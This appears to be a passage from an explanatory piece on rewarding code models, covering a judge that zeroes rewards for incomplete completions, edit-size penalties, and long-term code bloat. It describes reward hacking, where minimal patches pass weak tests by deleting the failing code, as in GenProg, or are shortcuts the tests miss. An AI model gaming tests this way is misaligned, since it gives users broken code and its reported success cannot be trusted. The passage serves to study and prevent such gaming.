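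They also suspected that some suggestions were too short to be useful, because developers seemed to accept a promising start and later rewrite it. They added a second judge model that compares each completion with a reference and sets the reward to zero if the completion is less complete, for example if it contains a function's first line but not its body. The judge allows shorter code if it does the whole job. This check would work well alongside an edit penalty because it could catch the unfinished changes that the penalty encourages.

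Weak tests create a further risk because the smallest edit that passes them may delete the code that triggers a failure, as most of GenProg's patches did. Among the correct repairs that Zhu and colleagues' supervised model made on new bug types, 21.3% changed fewer tokens than the reference fix. Some of these may be better fixes, but others may be shortcuts that the tests didn't catch.

Rewarding small edits could increase bloat over a program's lifetime. In the SlopCodeBench example, where an agent kept adding near-identical branches to one function, each new pair of branches is a small edit, while replacing them all with a loop is a large one. A model trained to minimise each change would tend to keep adding branches. The experiments with PRepair, CROCODIL and excess distance all scored single edits, so they can't show how often this happens. For agents that maintain the same code for months,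 it would be safer to apply the edit-size penalty only to requests for bug fixes and to reward larger reorganisations by their effect on the whole program.
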